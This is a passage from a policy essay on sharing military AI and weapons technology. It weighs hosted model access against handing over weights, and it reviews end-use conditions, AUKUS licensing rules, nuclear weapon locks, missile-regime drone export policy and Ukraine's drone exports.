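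Officials will disagree about the figure of 10 for the harm done by each month the rival gains, so they should check how far it could move without changing the choice. Handing over the weights brings 12 more in benefits than hosted access but gives the rival 1.5 more months on average, so it is better only if the harm per month is below 8. Withholding gives up 36 in benefits compared with hosted access and gives the rival 0.6 fewer months, so it is better only if the harm per month is above 60. Hosted access is the best choice between those two figures, so officials who put the harm at 15 and 50 can still agree on it.

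The choice between hosted access and weights is also sensitive to the other guesses. At a monthly cost of 10, releasing the weights would be the better choice if the chance of a leak from hosted access were above 20% instead of 15%, and nobody can estimate that chance to within five points. Hosted access would remain better than withholding until its leak risk reached 65%. These numbers therefore strongly support sharing the model but give much weaker support to a particular way of sharing it.

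Publishing the weights would give the rival all 12 months, a loss of 120. To match hosted access overall, publication would have to bring a benefit of 12.25 a month, about four times what hosted access brings. Few weapons could bring that much benefit by being shared. A tool for repairing software might, because thousands of defenders could use it and a rival's copy would do little harm.

The formula ignores reversibility, which can matter more than anything in the table. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that, after three months, a hostile government takes power in the ally's country and uses the model in ways that harm the supplier by 20 a month. A supplier that hosts the model would end access and lose the remaining nine months of benefits, worth 27. A supplier that handed over the weights would lose benefits of 36 and also suffer harm of 180. Weighted by the one-in-ten chance, these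 losses lower the result for hosted access from 27 to 24.3, and the result for weights from 24 to 2.4.

The calculation also leaves out armed groups, which might never have matched the capability without a leak, so the harm would not end after 12 months. It doesn't count civilians the ally might hurt unless somebody adds them. Because it uses averages, it treats a tiny chance of catastrophe like a certain small loss. A government doesn't have to treat the two as equal, and it probably shouldn't for anything close to a biological weapon.

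Another simplification is that nobody reacts to the supplier's choice. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) describes a trade-off between cutting a rival off from a technology, which holds the rival back for a time, and keeping it dependent, which gives it less reason to build its own. If a refusal makes the rival work harder, the 12 months may become nine. An ally that is refused may also build its own version or buy one from somebody else.

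### Conditions and how they fail

Suppliers try to reduce the risks of sharing by attaching conditions. American conditions on weapons rest mainly on the Arms Export Control Act and the Foreign Assistance Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation*. The State Department administers the Arms Export Control Act through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

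An end-use promise depends on the supplier's willingness to punish a breach. Turkey bought American weapons on terms that limited them to purposes such as self-defence, then used them to invade Cyprus in 1974. Congress imposed an arms embargo the next year. Turkey responded by shutting down American operations at bases on its territory, and Congress lifted the embargo in 1978, while Turkish troops were still on the island. With software, the supplier may never learn of a breach, because a model running on an isolated network sends no data back.

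Suppliers also require recipients to get their consent before passing an item on. They often discover a violation only when the item turns up somewhere else. CNN reported in 2019 that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had passed American-made armoured vehicles and other weapons to militias in Yemen. The requirement can also drive away customers who would comply with it. In the 2000s the European company Thales Alenia Space marketed satellites without ITAR-controlled parts, so that Chinese rockets could launch them without American permission.

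A reduced export version gives the recipient less to misuse. The United States supplied one for years through GPS, its satellite navigation system, by deliberately degrading the civilian signal so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. Users got round this with ground stations at known positions, which measured the error and broadcast corrections. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was itself broadcasting corrections that brought the error below ten metres. A developer could similarly remove an AI model's skill at writing attack code, but a recipient with the weights can try to restore that skill through further training.

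The government may also change the limit that the reduced version was built to meet. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American limits on sales to China. Calcara and Meyers recount that the US government blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December said it would permit sales of the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing performance.

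Inspectors who want to control AI have to concentrate on hardware, because nobody can count the copies of a file. They can count missiles, though this is harder during a war, when it matters most. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion worth of sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine, 59% of the total value of weapons that required special monitoring.

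Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that countries should receive the most advanced chips only if they regulate the training of frontier models under international supervision. Each chip would have an identity number in a register, and auditors would check random samples. Auditors could also send a cryptographic challenge to random chips in a data centre. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, and the check doesn't reveal the content of the work. Belfield thinks chips are a good point of control because only one to three companies operate at many steps of the supply chain, but he admits that his case weakens if developers find ways to train powerful models with less computing power or across scattered sites. Inspectors could also learn secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In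 Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that visitors to a data centre might collect details of its hardware and security weaknesses.

Withdrawing access takes effect fastest. In March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and the satellite company Maxar suspended Ukrainian accounts on an American government imagery service. Washington resumed sharing when Ukraine accepted its ceasefire proposal, so cutting off access can work as pressure. But other recipients also see that they could be cut off, and the sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave many more governments a reason to prepare for that.

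### The price of revocable access

Satellite navigation shows how much governments will pay to avoid depending on a service that someone else can switch off. The United States stopped blurring the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Russia then brought its GLONASS system back into full use, while China paid for a new system, BeiDou, and Europe paid for another, Galileo. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. The United States tried to discourage Galileo, and its deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers in December 2001 to raise concerns about it. The EU approved the money for Galileo three months later.

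Woodward and Rogoyski think the possibility of denial alone explains these systems. That goes a little too far for Galileo, which European governments also wanted for jobs, industry and prestige. Still, even close allies protected by American troops paid for a second set of satellites. The United States lost some of its leverage, and its allies duplicated a system with money they could have spent on other defence needs. Ordinary users gained, because most receivers now work better by combining signals from several systems.

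Britain later had the same problem with Galileo. It had contributed about £1.2 billion to the project and had been a treaty partner for many years, but when it left the EU it became an outsider under the rules and lost its place in the encrypted service for governments and armed forces. In 2018 it began planning a British system, at an estimated cost of £3–5 billion, but it gave up the plan in 2020 because the cost was too high.

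Independence from a foreign frontier model costs even more. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. They also cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. Many governments that build data centres to escape American cloud companies therefore end up depending on American chips. The United Arab Emirates instead accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access.

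A cheaper hedge is to store the weights of an open model and keep enough computing power to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot, for example, recommends 64 or more accelerator chips to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise governments to practise switching to the stored model, so that losing a foreign service would limit their work but not stop it. The best open models are Chinese, which makes this option a problem for American officials.

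The supplier loses from this mistrust even if it never cuts off an ally's access. In the invented example, hosted access brought a benefit of 3 a month. If the ally fears a cut-off and uses the model only for unimportant work, the benefit might fall to 2. The result would then drop from 27 to 15, below the 24 for handing over weights. The power to withdraw access is therefore worth most to a supplier that can convince its allies it will rarely use it.

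Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments negotiate guarantees like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies, and remedies. They say such guarantees are never fully credible. But a guarantee would at least make a sudden cut-off embarrassing and possibly expensive. Most customers who lost access in June 2026 had no contractual remedy.

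### Sharing among allies

AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021, has gone furthest in setting terms in advance. One part is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and a second covers technologies such as AI. In an early trial in Britain in April 2023, the three countries flew drones that worked together to find and track military targets. They retrained the AI models during the flights and exchanged them with one another.

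Requiring a separate American licence for each new version would make this kind of work very slow. Since September 2024, exporters have not needed a licence for most transfers of weapons, technical data and services among approved organisations in the three countries. Even classified items qualify if they meet the conditions. In effect, the State Department now checks most recipients once, when they join, instead of at every delivery. The department's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), reports that more than 700 British and Australian organisations have been approved.

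The United States kept control over later transfers. A British company still needs the State Department's permission to send an American item on to a fourth country. It also needs permission to send on a weapon it made in Britain from American technical data received under the exemption, and presumably a targeting model trained on such data. The department refused one commenter's request to let Britain and Australia decide on transfers to NATO members and other close allies. It did add an exemption for supporting the three countries' armed forces, because the original one didn't apply outside their territory.

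An excluded technology list keeps the most sensitive items under ordinary licensing. The 2024 rule removed some drone items from the list's missile exclusions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of 'License Free' Defense Trade* (2024). The final rule did not extend the exemption to a broader range of items (DLA Piper, 2026). Exports outside the exemption have deadlines of 30 days for agreements between governments and 45 days for others. In *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*, Robertson (2024) reports that two senior House Republicans complained that American restrictions could still hinder competition with China. Their complaint has some force, because a partnership for advanced technology gains less from an exemption that leaves out the most advanced items. But a leak of those items would also do the most harm,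 so a supplier using the method above would assess them individually.

Governments have also made narrower arrangements outside AUKUS. In September 2026 Britain and the United States announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems that can work together in places such as sea lanes and airspace, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). That month Britain also updated its standing licence for the fighter aircraft it is developing with Japan and Italy, and issued another for "de-minimis" defence exports, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026).

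NATO chose to buy a finished product. In March 2025 its communications agency signed a contract with Palantir for a version of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that American forces later used against Iran. NATO did not publish the price. It said the purchase took only six months from stating the requirement, one of the fastest in its history, and that its operational command would start using the system within 30 days.

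The purchase gave NATO's headquarters a system that the alliance would have needed years to develop, and its staff can now work from the same kind of picture as their American colleagues. But the headquarters now depends on an American company, governed by American law, for updates and repairs. A common headquarters can accept this dependence more easily than a national army can, because NATO already relies on the United States for much of its intelligence. The members' own forces would still need the kind of practice the 18th Airborne Corps had.

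Ukraine has data that its richer partners can't buy elsewhere. The Ukrainian system OCHI has drawn footage from more than 15,000 frontline drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours of video since 2022. A model trained on such footage learns what a tank looks like in mud, under camouflage netting or through a damaged camera, conditions that are hard to stage on a training ground.

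In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that the country would build a system for allies to train their AI models on its combat data. He described the data as valuable in negotiations with other countries. Ukraine's defence technology agency, Brave1, had also set up a secure environment with Palantir in which approved developers can train and test models for intercepting drones.

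This arrangement is the reverse of hosted access, since the recipient brings its model to the supplier's data. Ukraine can keep the raw video, which could reveal the positions and habits of its own crews. But the developer still leaves with a trained model, and Ukraine can't undo the training. Ukraine's best protection is that the data goes out of date. Russian units change their camouflage, vehicles and jamming, so a partner that wants its software to keep working has to come back for newer footage. This gives Ukraine influence over much larger partners, but only while the war keeps producing new data.

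### Sharing safety methods with a rival

A supplier can also benefit when its rival has a capability. In the formula, the monthly harm from rival possession is then negative, so a leak helps the supplier. The standard example is locks for nuclear weapons, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, which a rogue officer or an ally's troops might otherwise have been able to use. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the US government wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief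 lawyer, also described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

American officials withheld the more advanced lock technology. Engineers built later locks deep into the warhead, so explaining them fully would have revealed parts of the warhead's design and helped someone trying to defeat the lock. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Ding's cases as suggesting that sharing complex safety technologies requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that fear of revealing too much had kept the Clinton administration from sharing lock technology with China.

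They also reported that legal restrictions led the Bush administration to decide against giving Pakistan the locks after the attacks of September 2001. It sent other help, including helicopters and nuclear detection equipment. This case is awkward for the rule that law comes first, because restrictions meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons blocked a device for keeping them under control. Governments could fix that by exempting safety devices from the law. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a secret switch for disabling their weapons.

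The Soviet case mainly shows that a government can tell a rival about a safety measure at little risk when the idea is useful without the details. It does not prove that sharing worked. Soviet weapons later had locks, but it is hard to know how much American advice contributed to them. Better locks could also have made Soviet leaders more willing to spread weapons among units in the field.

Some of this carries over to AI. The main difference is that many methods for making AI safer also make it more useful, whereas a nuclear lock does not make the bomb more powerful. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that training a model on human ratings of its answers improves both its behaviour and its performance. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposes sharing methods that improve safety much more than capability. In its hypothetical example, a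 method makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Sharing that method would be beneficial unless each percentage point of extra rival capability does more than 12.5 times as much harm as a point of extra rival safety does good. Nobody can yet measure gains in safety or capability that precisely.

Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds of cooperation by asking whether each would advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. They judge two of them safer:

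- methods for verifying claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a training run used
- shared protocols, such as standards for reporting accidents

They consider shared infrastructure riskier because a rival could use the same computers and software to build more capable models. They also consider joint testing riskier because a test of whether a model can help make a nuclear or biological weapon may contain sensitive knowledge about those weapons.

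Sheehan partly disagrees. He thinks approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities would be among the most valuable things to share, though he accepts that there is a fine line between testing for an ability and learning how to build it. The history of nuclear locks suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. American testers could tell their Chinese counterparts which abilities they look for and how they decide that a result is alarming, much as McNaughton described the locks in public, but keep the actual questions and answers about pathogens to themselves. Sheehan suggests something similar as a fallback when technical exchanges are too risky.

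He also insists that this should not become a bargain in which China promises more safety in exchange for chips. Each government would share what it wants the other to adopt and continue its own safety work whatever the other did. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* endorses this approach and would include methods for keeping AI models inside secure environments.

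China may have useful methods to offer in return. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column. The columnist thinks Chinese officials already take the risks seriously but need persuading that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back. Pakistan was similarly suspicious of American locks. Such suspicion is a good reason to share methods that Chinese engineers can build and check for themselves. For tools that both sides must use, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the code in public and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws.

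## Selling armed drones under the missile control regime

Armed drones give the longest record of what happens when a supplier withholds a capability and later sells it. The United States began arming drones in 2001, turned down most foreign requests for them over the next decade and a half, and then relaxed its policy in steps. The early models contained little AI, since a crew on the ground flew them by satellite link and chose every target. Newer drones are more autonomous, but even with the early ones, officials had to weigh much the same advantages, risks and commitments as they now do for AI software.

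### Why a missile agreement covers drones

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members later extended it to cover missiles that could carry chemical or biological weapons. The regime is a political commitment. Its 35 members apply common guidelines through their own export laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

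The MTCR guidelines are strictest for Category I, which includes any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders took 500 kg as the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 km as the range a state would need in a compact region such as the Middle East. Under the guidelines, members apply a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever the buyer wants them for. They may approve one on "rare occasions", but may never export a factory for making such systems. Category II includes drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load, and members have more freedom to approve those exports.

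Officials have to consider range and payload together, because an operator can trade fuel for cargo. A drone that normally flies 1,500 km with 300 kg belongs in Category I if it could also fly 300 km with 500 kg.

Drones came under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) because a government could put a warhead in a large one and use it as a crude cruise missile. The MTCR handbook (2017) lists target and reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles. The guidelines exempt aircraft with a pilot on board, although a fighter can carry a nuclear bomb much further than 300 km, so the American MQ-9 Reaper faced a stricter export test than the F-16. CNAS's *A new U.S. policy makes it (somewhat) easier to export drones* (2018) describes drones as more like aeroplanes than missiles. That description fits the Reaper, which is slow and designed to return, but it fits the one-way attack drones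 that armies now use in large numbers much less well.

The 500 kg threshold also left plenty of room for competitors. The payloads below are approximate published figures.

| Drone | Country | Payload | Category by payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9A Reaper | United States | 1,700 kg | I |
| Akinci | Turkey | 1,500 kg | I |
| Wing Loong II | China | 480 kg | II, narrowly |
| CH-4 | China | 345 kg | II |
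| Bayraktar TB2 | Turkey | 150 kg | II |
| Shahed-136 | Iran | 50 kg | II |

Turkey belongs to the MTCR, but it could sell the TB2 freely because the presumption of denial never applied to a drone that small. China is not a member, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. The Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that China has exported Category I drones despite that commitment.

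### American policy from 2015 to 2026

Britain received Reapers in 2007 and armed them, but the United States refused to sell armed drones to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) allowed sales of armed drones in principle, but kept the presumption of denial and required buyers to promise to use them lawfully. In 2018 the Trump administration replaced this policy with one meant to avoid "ceding export opportunities to competitors", in the words of a U.S. government fact sheet.

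American officials had also been asking the other MTCR members since 2017 to relax the guidelines for slower drones. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* explains that members can change the control list only by consensus. After three years the United States still didn't have consensus, and in July 2020 it acted alone. In *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*, Ortagus (2020) announced that the government would use its "national discretion" to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. The Reaper flies at less than 500 km/h, so it qualified. The new policy did not alter the agreement's text, and the other members had no legal means of stopping it.

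The White House argued that outdated standards were hurting American industry and holding back allies, BSS reported. R. Clarke Cooper, a State Department official, said the drones in question posed "no risk" of delivering weapons of mass destruction, according to Airforce Technology. Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for the issue, defended the decision in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) as a responsible way to apply the presumption of denial.

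Critics saw the Trump administration's loosening of drone export rules as a commercial decision. *In Victory for Lobbyists, Trump Administration Loosens Drone Export Rules* (Summers, 2020) pointed out that members had followed the guidelines although they were not legally binding. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that if members relaxed the rules for drones because armies use them in ordinary wars, somebody could later make the same case for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles.

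Van Diepen's objection has held up better than the older fear that buyers would convert drones into cruise missiles, a risk that RAND, an American research institute, played down in 2014 and 2018. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* now makes the argument he predicted, calling for more radical reform and describing the targeted spread of faster and more lethal American missiles and drones as "part of the solution".

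The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews those for fighter aircraft. An American official told Reuters that the aim was for the United States to become "the premier drone provider" and stop leaving the market to its Turkish and Chinese competitors. Reuters also reported that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia (both cited in Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

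The 2025 change was smaller than the Saudi example suggests. The Reaper had been free of the presumption of denial since 2020, and the State Department approved a sale of eight MQ-9Bs, a newer version, to Qatar in March 2025. The change probably matters more for jet-powered drones built to fly with fighters, because many of them exceed 800 km/h. Al-Monitor (2025) names Kratos and Anduril, which both make such aircraft, among the companies that would benefit. The Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* welcomed the decision but called for new non-proliferation standards and safeguards to accompany it.

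The MTCR is not the only reason for American caution. Kuramitsu notes that the United States had not sold or given large drones to Ukraine because it feared that advanced technology would fall into enemy hands. It did send Ukraine hundreds of small Switchblade drones, from which Russia could learn much less.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that made it easier to export some civilian drones to allies and partners, including certain drones that spray aerosols, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026). Farmers use sprayers on crops, but arms-control experts have long worried that somebody could use them to spread chemical or biological agents. In August a second rule raised the flight time at which national security controls apply to certain drones from 30 minutes to three hours, as Cassidy Levy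 Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* explains. Controls on military users and the missile-technology control on drones with a range of 300 km stayed in place.

In January, Commerce reasoned that consumers could now cheaply buy what had once been a military advantage, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base*. The department also wanted to support an American industry that the armed forces rely on. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) reports that the White House announced tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones on the day the August rule came out. A February order on arms sales had similar industrial aims, according to the blog post *Trump's America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026).

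American manufacturers are selling more large drones, but it is hard to tell how much the new interpretation contributed. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* puts signed deals for the MQ-9B at $12 billion. GA-ASI (2026), the manufacturer, says close to a dozen nations fly it or have ordered it, including Britain, Germany, Denmark, Belgium and Poland. Italy ordered two more of the older MQ-9A in September, according to *Italian Air Force orders two MQ-9A Block 5 Reaper drones* (Singsit, 2026). All six countries are NATO allies and members of the MTCR, so they had a good chance of approval under the old interpretation too.

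### Who supplied the buyers that Washington refused

Four sources show how other suppliers filled the market. In 2018, RAND published a study that Congress had ordered, and the Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones* describes the results. SIPRI records deliveries of major weapons, and Al Jazeera used its figures in January 2023 to compare American and Chinese exports over about a decade. *Who's Prone to Drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) records which countries sought and obtained armed drones in each year from 1994 to 2019. Molly Campbell's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), for CNAS, covers individual sales.

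| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Drone exports up to 2018 | The United States approved 103 drones, few of them armed; China sold to at least nine states |
| SIPRI | Combat drones delivered in about a decade | China delivered 282 to 17 countries; the United States delivered 12 to two |
| Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann | States that obtained armed drones, 2011–2019 | 18 states, 11 of which bought from China |
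| CNAS | Sales of armed drones since 2018 | About two-thirds Turkish, a quarter Chinese and under a tenth American |

These counts use different units, so a state that bought 50 drones in one deal counts for much more in SIPRI's figures than in the others. All show that the United States supplied a small share of exported armed drones while it led the world in making them. They also show Turkey overtaking China, which happened too late to appear in a study that ended in 2018.

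Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann's study comes closest to showing why armed drones spread. Until 2010, democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to obtain them, after allowing for other differences between countries. From 2011, when China entered the export market, non-democracies became significantly more likely to get them. The more likely explanation is that many non-democracies had already wanted armed drones but had nobody to buy them from. A general rise in interest as drones became famous would presumably have increased demand among democracies too. If so, the American refusal to sell them had worked for as long as there was no other willing supplier.

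Refusals also helped create new suppliers. Turkey asked for armed American drones, did not get them, and built the TB2. By early 2025, its manufacturer, Baykar, reported TB2 export contracts with 34 countries. Canada stopped supplying cameras for the TB2 after Azerbaijan used the drone against Armenian forces in 2020, and Turkey fitted a camera of its own. But Turkey wanted an independent arms industry and would probably have built a drone eventually even if the United States had sold it Reapers.

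Israel had been exporting drones for much longer. SIPRI estimated that Israel supplied about 61% of the drones exported between 1985 and 2014, most of them for surveillance. Israel follows the MTCR guidelines without being a member, and it has sold Azerbaijan and India weapons that fall below the Category I threshold.

### Testing "if we do not sell, others will"

The Mitchell Institute (2022), an air-power research centre, argues that tight American controls left a gap in the market that China and others exploited. Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all bought Chinese drones after Washington turned them down, which supports this argument. Defense News' *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales* (2018) describes similar findings by RAND, including Chinese plans for a drone factory in Saudi Arabia.

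The Chinese drones were not equal substitutes, however. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale in 2019, about three years after receiving them. The same year, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one fully working CH-4 out of more than ten.

A refusal can therefore reduce what a buyer gets even if another country makes the sale. Suppose a refused buyer waits two years, then gets a drone that is fit to fly half as often as the American one. Over ten years, it gets the equivalent of four years' use of the American drone, so the refusal removes 60% of the capability. If the substitute arrives after six months and works 90% as well, the refusal removes less than 15%. These numbers are invented, but the first case resembles the market around 2014 and the second is closer to today's. In 2023, Turkey even sold Saudi Arabia the Akinci, which is above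 the Category I threshold, with plans for local production.

The effect of refusing a sale also depends on how useful armed drones are. Shephard's *Threat of armed UAV proliferation questioned* quotes an earlier RAND paper's view that they are "rarely transformative", because other weapons can do most of the same things. The usual counterexample is Azerbaijan, which used Turkish drones and other imported weapons in 2020 to destroy much of Armenia's armour and artillery, as Carnegie Mellon University describes. This is compatible with RAND's view, because Armenia's air defences were mostly old, and slow drones do badly against good defences. Ukraine's TB2s became much less useful once Russia had organised its air defences in 2022. Armed drones are therefore most useful to a government against rebels, civilians and weak neighbours. Those uses are also the most likely to trouble a supplier that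 has to apply tests like those in the Arms Trade Treaty.

Even if another country would certainly sell a buyer armed drones, that alone does not justify an American sale. Supporters of sales reply that American conditions restrain buyers more than Chinese ones do. The UAE flew Chinese Wing Loong II drones in Libya despite a UN arms embargo, and the BBC traced a strike that killed 26 cadets in Tripoli in January 2020 to one of them. American conditions might have prevented that. But the UAE also passed American armoured vehicles to militias in Yemen, and in 2018 its partner Saudi Arabia hit a school bus there with an American-made bomb, killing 40 children. No study seems to have compared how the same buyers behave with American and Chinese drones, so the claim that American sales restrain buyers remains much less well supported than the claim that buyers refused by the United States turn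 to its competitors.

The case for selling is strongest when the buyer is a rich state that already has armed drones from another supplier. Refusing to sell it another dozen would delay its buildup very little, and a sale may give the supplier some influence through its control of spare parts and updates. Refusing still makes sense if the buyer is likely to use the drones unlawfully, because the supplier avoids sharing responsibility for the attacks even if it can't prevent them.

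### Smaller drones that find their own targets

The MTCR's founders worried about large payloads, but many of the drones that governments now sell are small. One kind, the loitering munition, circles over an area, then dives into a target and explodes. Israel's Harpy, one of the earliest, flies to an area its crew has chosen, searches for radar signals and attacks the source without further instructions. It is therefore an autonomous weapon system (one that selects and attacks targets by itself once activated), although it uses a simple sensor and very little of what people now call AI.

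Israel sold Harpy drones to China in 1994. When China sent them back for an upgrade in 2004, the United States pressed Israel to keep them, and Israel returned them the next year without the upgrade. China later displayed a very similar weapon of its own. Withholding the upgrade probably delayed an improvement, but China had already had about ten years to study the original.

Iran gave up even more control over the Shahed-136. It began supplying these one-way attack drones to Russia in 2022 and then helped Russia build a factory for them. The drone's 50 kg payload is far below the Category I threshold, so the rule against exporting factories would not have applied even if Iran had been a member. However, a UN Security Council resolution restricted Iranian transfers of items on the MTCR's list until October 2023, which gave the voluntary list some legal force. Britain, France and the United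 States said the deliveries broke the resolution, which Iran and Russia denied. Russia now builds and modifies the drones itself, so Iran can no longer stop their use by cutting off supplies. The United States has also copied the design, and in December 2025 its forces announced the deployment of a low-cost attack drone based on a captured Shahed.

Exporters may not know how much autonomy buyers use. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions had attacked retreating forces in Libya in 2020. The panel described the munitions as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had chosen a target without human help. A government that wants to limit autonomous use through end-use conditions would need access to the drone's records, and most loitering munitions destroy theirs on impact.

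GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* finds that today's drones can't yet carry out missions reliably without human control on complex battlefields. More capable models may change that, but the best ones need too much computing power to run on a drone. An army can run a smaller model on the drone or connect the drone to a larger model elsewhere, over a link that an enemy may jam.

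Where the model runs also affects how much control an exporter keeps. The buyer gets the weights if the model runs on the drone, but only hosted access if it runs on the supplier's computers. Buyers will usually prefer the model on the drone, because it works under jamming and nobody can switch it off remotely, so market pressure favours the version that spreads more easily.

### Ukraine's decision to export

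Ukraine largely stopped exporting weapons after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, because its own forces needed everything its factories could make. By 2025 those factories could produce far more than the government could afford to buy. That September President Volodymyr Zelensky announced controlled exports, with supplies for the front coming first, stockpiles second and foreign customers last.

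The economic argument for exporting drones is good when factories can make more than the army can buy. If a factory can make 1,000 drones a month and the army can pay for 600, selling the other 400 takes none from the front, and the profits can buy more. But a shortage of chips, motors or engineers would make the army and foreign customers compete for the same supply. The government therefore has to know what limits each factory's output, which will be difficult because manufacturers who want to export have a reason to overstate their spare capacity.

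Proliferation to Russia is a smaller risk for Ukraine than it would be for most exporters. Russian troops routinely recover crashed Ukrainian drones, so they would learn little from the export of a model that has been in service for a year. They could learn much more from a design that has not yet reached the front, or from the newest guidance software. Ukraine can reduce that danger by exporting older versions, which is a smaller sacrifice when armies replace designs every few months. It can also set terms for resale, though these would be as hard to enforce as any other exporter's.

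Ukraine also shares designs for production abroad. In 2025 Britain agreed to mass-produce a Ukrainian interceptor drone called Octopus, mainly to supply Ukraine. British factories are safer from Russian attack, and Ukraine gets more interceptors than it could pay for alone. In return, Britain learns how to make a drone that has worked in combat, and Ukraine can't take that knowledge back. Ukraine keeps more control over its combat data than over its designs, because the raw video can stay in its own systems.

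### What is left to control

In February 2026 RAND published another report on the subject, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the report finds that the United States no longer has a technological monopoly in either field, and that excessive controls could weaken US industry and push partners towards Chinese products. It recommends focusing controls on specialised military training data instead of hardware that is available everywhere, and giving the Commerce Department's export bureau more money and technical expertise.

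American refusals to sell large drones lost much of their effect once other countries could sell similar aircraft. Controls on the most advanced chips would also fail to restrict many AI-guided drones, which need only cheap commercial processors, but combat footage is much harder to replace.

Data would also be hard to control because officials would have to define military data, when a civilian film of a lorry can help train a targeting model. They would then have to decide how much of it a model can be trained on before the model itself needs a licence. As SIPRI has explained, existing lists already cover some software and technology made for particular weapons, but an official can't tell from a file of weights which footage was used to train the model. The control would work best before training, while the owner of the footage can still decide who uses it.

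*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND report, concludes that export controls can buy time but may not contain AI permanently. Sytsma expects that in the long run, controlling AI models will matter less than controlling what people need to cause harm with them. For an attack drone, that includes physical parts such as the explosive and the fuse. Controls on these parts would do little to slow a state such as China or Iran, which makes its own. They could do more against an armed group, which may find guidance software online but still has to obtain a working warhead.

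## Exporting AI chips and model weights

Very few companies can make the best AI chips, whereas many states can make explosives and fuses. Nvidia and a handful of other American firms design the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Since 2022 the US government has used this advantage to limit the computing power that China can buy, though it has changed its rules several times on how much companies can sell and to whom.

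### The first controls on chips

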